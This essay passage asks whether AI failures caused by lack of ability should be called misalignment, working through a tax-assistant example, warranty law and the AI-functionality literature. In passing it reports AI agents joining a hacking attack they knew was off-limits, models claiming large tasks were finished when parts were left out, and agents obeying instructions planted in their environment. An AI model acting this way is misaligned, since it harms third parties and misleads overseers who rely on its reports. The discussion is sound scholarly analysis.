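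The problem with the argument from roles is that a role has standards of both skill and conduct, and people usually distinguish between them. An accountant who doesn't know a rule is incompetent, but one who knows she is guessing and bills the client anyway is dishonest. A professional body might require training for the first and expel the second, so it would want to know which it was dealing with.

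Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant mostly by its conduct. It doesn't manipulate the person it helps, respects their autonomy and values, and may refuse to harm others. It is also aware when it doesn't know what the person wants. It would be strange if a good assistant had to admit that uncertainty but not uncertainty about a tax rule. The argument from roles is therefore a strong reason to object when an assistant doesn't say it is guessing, but a weaker reason to call its missing knowledge misalignment.

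*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, separates the causes in a similar way. The document is Anthropic's own written standard for how its models should behave in their role. It attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or insufficiently helpful behaviour to harmful values, to limited knowledge (including a model's knowledge of itself), or to a lack of the wisdom to act well on good values and knowledge. Anthropic wants its models to have good values, knowledge and wisdom, but the document doesn't treat ignorance as a kind of bad values.

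### Could a new brochure align the product?

The first argument against calling such failures misalignment is that mistakes and misalignment need different remedies. For mistakes, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests making the system more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect, and releasing it in stages. For misalignment, it recommends better supervision during training. In case that fails, it also recommends treating the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access.

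In variant (a), somebody has to teach the model the tax rule, or the company has to stop advertising that it can handle such returns. Treating the model as an untrusted insider would not produce the right figure. Christiano gave a similar reason for leaving competence out of his definition.

Extra skill also doesn't reliably make a model honest. Jha and colleagues note that a model trained to do better at mathematics may also invent more facts. They cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which had higher hallucination rates than the earlier GPT-4.5.

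If failing at an advertised task counts as misalignment, a company can align its assistant by editing the advertisement. A company that promised 99% accuracy and delivered 94% could change the number on its website, and the model would become aligned without behaving any differently. Two companies could also sell the same model, and it would be aligned at only one of them because they advertise it differently.

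This result is right for a warranty, because a seller who promises less owes less, but it is very odd for alignment. In variant (d), the company could add "Filing confirmations may be inaccurate" to its website, but that wouldn't reassure anyone worried about a system that knowingly displays false confirmations.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a good reply, which is that the seller doesn't set the standards of a role alone. They want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards, and bakery owners would never agree to false confirmations. With this reply, the argument still works in variant (d), but the advertisement no longer determines what counts as misaligned, because the standard comes from a wider agreement. If bakery owners and everyone else accept 94% accuracy for tax software, the assistant meets the standard, and the false claim of 99% is the company's fault.

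### A word that carries a warning

The other main argument against the wider use is that it would make the word "misalignment" less useful as a warning. Großmann describes a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated it and called it a "misalignment incident", in which AI agents recognised that they weren't meant to carry out the attack and took part anyway. If the word also covers a wrong figure on a tax return, a government official who reads that misalignment incidents have doubled can't tell whether the increase is in attacks like this one or in accounting errors.

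Counting inability as misalignment also makes measurements harder to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examines models that show misaligned behaviour after further training. Such training can make a model worse at recalling facts, so it gives more wrong answers and appears more misaligned even if its dispositions haven't changed. The paper therefore flags any model whose capability score falls more than five percentage points below that of the model it came from. A researcher who counted inability as misalignment would have no reason to make this check.

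*No More, No Less* (2026) found that capability and alignment were only weakly linked in agents that work through the command line. The test placed instructions throughout the agents' working environment, some relevant to the user's task and others distracting. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability but comparatively low alignment with the task, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment score was much closer to its capability score. The most common failure was following both kinds of instruction. Agents often did the user's task and then something extra, so a single reliability score would not show what went wrong.

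Even people who want to keep the narrow meaning find it difficult to do so consistently. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) says that alignment is about whether a robot should do something, not whether it could. Yet one of its examples of misalignment is a robot that picks up a bag of chips so forcefully that it crushes them, which could easily happen because the robot can't control its grip.

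*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses a distinction that is easier to measure, between consistent and inconsistent failures. It associates consistent failures with pursuing a wrong goal and compares inconsistent ones, which users can often fix by trying again, to industrial accidents. But consistent failures don't prove that a model has a wrong goal, since ignorance can also cause them.

Grietzer reports that many mainstream AI researchers regard steady progress on reliability as alignment work, while researchers who worry about an AI takeover reject it as "safety-washed capabilities research". If inability counts as misalignment, a company can claim a large safety budget by including its spending on ordinary product improvements, even if it never studies its models' goals.

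The most serious objection to the narrow use is that it could mislead customers. A company could truthfully call its assistant "aligned" because the model sincerely tries to prepare tax returns, and the bakery owner would take this to mean that it can prepare them. But the remedy is to hold the company to what its customers reasonably understand, as the FTC does with other advertising. Researchers can still use the technical meaning in their papers, provided that companies can't cite it to defend misleading claims on their websites.

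### Does the product work at all?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that both sides skip a step, because scholars and policymakers ask whether AI systems have the right values before anyone has established that the systems work. They think a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market, since it has few benefits to weigh against its harms.

They based their argument on a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalism professionals compiled. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 where the technology was presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm. They divided the cases among themselves, labelled the cause of each failure, and revised the labels in meetings until they had four groups.

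| Group | What went wrong | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The task makes no scientific sense, or the necessary data can't exist | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Faulty design, faulty implementation or a missing safety feature | Idaho's formula for limits on disability assistance, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records |
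| Failures after deployment | Unfamiliar conditions, deliberate attacks or unplanned uses | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | The seller falsified, overstated or misrepresented what the product could do | Amazon promoted facial recognition at lower confidence settings than it later said police should use |

Raji and colleagues chose cases in which something had failed, so their collection illustrates the many ways to sell a product that doesn't work but can't show how often AI products fail. The case most like the bakery owner's is ScaleFactor, a startup that claimed its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, human accountants did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again.

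Variants (a) and (b) would both be engineering failures, although the model had the ability only in (b), so the groups do not depend on what the model could have done. Variant (c) is an unplanned use. Variant (d) resembles a smoke detector that Nest Labs recalled in 2014 because an accidental wave of the hand could switch it off. In both cases, the product lacked a safeguard against staying silent when silence was dangerous.

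Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of a working product and find each incomplete. "Fit for its intended use" fails because some intended uses are impossible. "Lives up to the vendor's claims" fails because a vendor can choose claims too modest to solve the buyer's problem. "Meets the expectations of everyone concerned" is too broad, because people also expect products to be fair and to respect their privacy.

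Warranty law uses versions of all three definitions, and it works fairly well despite their weaknesses. A buyer can bring a claim even if the advertised use is impossible, because a product sold for something it can't do is unfit for that use. If the seller's claims are too modest, an implied warranty may still protect the buyer. Courts also limit expectations to what a reasonable buyer would think the product does. The combination is a better way to decide who should pay than any one of the definitions.

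This supports Raji and colleagues' main practical point, that ordinary law can deal with many of these failures. They discuss consumer protection, product liability, warranties and fraud. In some product liability cases, courts accept circumstantial evidence of a defect when a product fails to do what it was obviously made to do. That would help an injured person who can't find out why an AI system failed.

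They are rather too confident about warranties, though. They write that an AI product that doesn't work will breach both implied warranties, which overlooks disclaimers and the dispute over whether software counts as goods. They also understate the remedy, which they put at roughly the value of the sale, whereas NCR had to pay more than four times the contract price.

A bigger weakness is that many people in Raji and colleagues' cases never bought anything. Michigan's MiDAS system produced more than 20,000 false accusations of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. He had no purchase contract to rely on. Raji and colleagues answer that other laws also become easier to use when a system doesn't work. For example, a government agency must not make arbitrary decisions, and it can hardly defend a decision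 that came from a broken program.

### What has changed since 2022

Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent AI system "extremely premature". They argued that a system has to work at all before it can be dangerous because it works too well. That argument was easier to believe in 2022, when their examples included a Google search feature that answered a question about seizures with a list of things not to do.

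Governments now take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk.

Scientific assessments now cover both products that don't work and loss of control. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), whose writing group included Raji, has separate sections on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates reliability from loss of control, but treats both as malfunctions.

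The argument that a system must first work also assumes that "working" is a single property. But a system can fail at its assigned job and still be dangerously good at something else, as in the hacking incident that METR investigated. One of the agents gave this as a reason for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it." If that statement is reasonably accurate, inability was part of the cause of the misbehaviour.

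Raji and colleagues are still right that a benefits agency should find out whether its fraud detector works before it discusses the detector's values. But developers of the most capable systems have to work on both problems at once.

### A middle position

One could keep "misaligned" for aims and conduct but apply it to both the company and the model. In variant (a), the model is not misaligned, because it tried to apply the tax rule and couldn't, but the company's decision to sell it for that job may be. The model's statements about its own work need a separate judgment.

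A company's decision can arguably be called misaligned, too. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, economists have long studied how one person's interests can diverge from those of the person they work for. If a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, some will recommend repairs that customers don't need. A tax company that earns the same subscription fee for right and wrong returns is in a similar position, unless wrong returns hurt its business.

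But a broken promise doesn't prove bad motives. NCR sincerely expected its system to work. A company that says what its product is for should test it on that kind of work. If the tax company tested its assistant on returns like its customers' and missed a gap by bad luck, it made a mistake. If it knew about the gap, or avoided testing so that it wouldn't find out, it put its sales ahead of its customers.

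Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers some evidence about false claims by models, drawn from one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two older Anthropic models. On large tasks, the models often left parts out and reported that they had finished. When the researcher asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. The model evidently had this information in some form, so an honest mistake is less likely. The researcher acknowledges that he uses models for unusually hard work, and that in many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the problem was a lack of ability.

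People can disagree about whether to call current AIs misaligned without disagreeing about the specific claims behind the label. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current systems "pretty aligned" objected to the post's tone but not to any of its particular claims.

The table applies the middle position to the tax assistant and adds the answer from warranty law.

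| Variant | Is the model misaligned in how it did the task? | Is the company's decision to sell it for the task misaligned? | Is what the model told the owner misaligned? | Did the company break a warranty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Cannot apply the tax rule | No, if it tried | Yes, if the company knew of the gap or avoided looking for it | Yes, if it could tell that the figure was unreliable and gave no warning | Yes |
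| (b) Could calculate the figure but guesses | Depends on why it guessed | Yes, if the company knew about the guessing; otherwise it was perhaps careless | Yes, if it could tell that it was guessing | Yes |
| (c) Values the bakery far too low | No, if it tried | The company never offered it for this task | Yes, if it could tell that the valuation was unreliable | Probably not |
| (d) Displays "Return filed" when nothing was filed | No, if it was unable to file | Yes, if the company knew that filings were failing and kept selling | Yes, if it knew that the message was false | Yes |

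In variant (a), the company can owe the owner money even though neither the model nor the company is misaligned. In variant (c), the model may be misaligned because it presented a wild guess as a valuation, but the owner probably has no warranty claim. So a court's finding that a company broke a warranty is not evidence of misalignment, and a company can't defend itself against a warranty claim by showing that its model passed an alignment test.

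The middle position leaves the disagreement between Christiano and Leike over variant (b) unresolved, but makes it less important to the owner, because the company has to pay under either definition.

The word "misaligned" keeps its meaning when applied to the company, because the company has interests and makes decisions. That separates this use from the wider one, though a critic could say it only adds another party to blame. Anyone who still dislikes the word can call the company careless or misleading, and the law already has remedies for both.

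A harder objection is that the middle position seems to reward ignorance. A model can't hide its uncertainty if it has no sign of being uncertain, so a developer could make its model look better by training it in a way that removes such signs. The model would then state wrong figures sincerely, and by the table, nothing it told the owner would be misaligned. But if the developer knew what the training would do to the model, the decision to train it that way would be misaligned, and so would the tax company's decision to sell the result if it knew as well.
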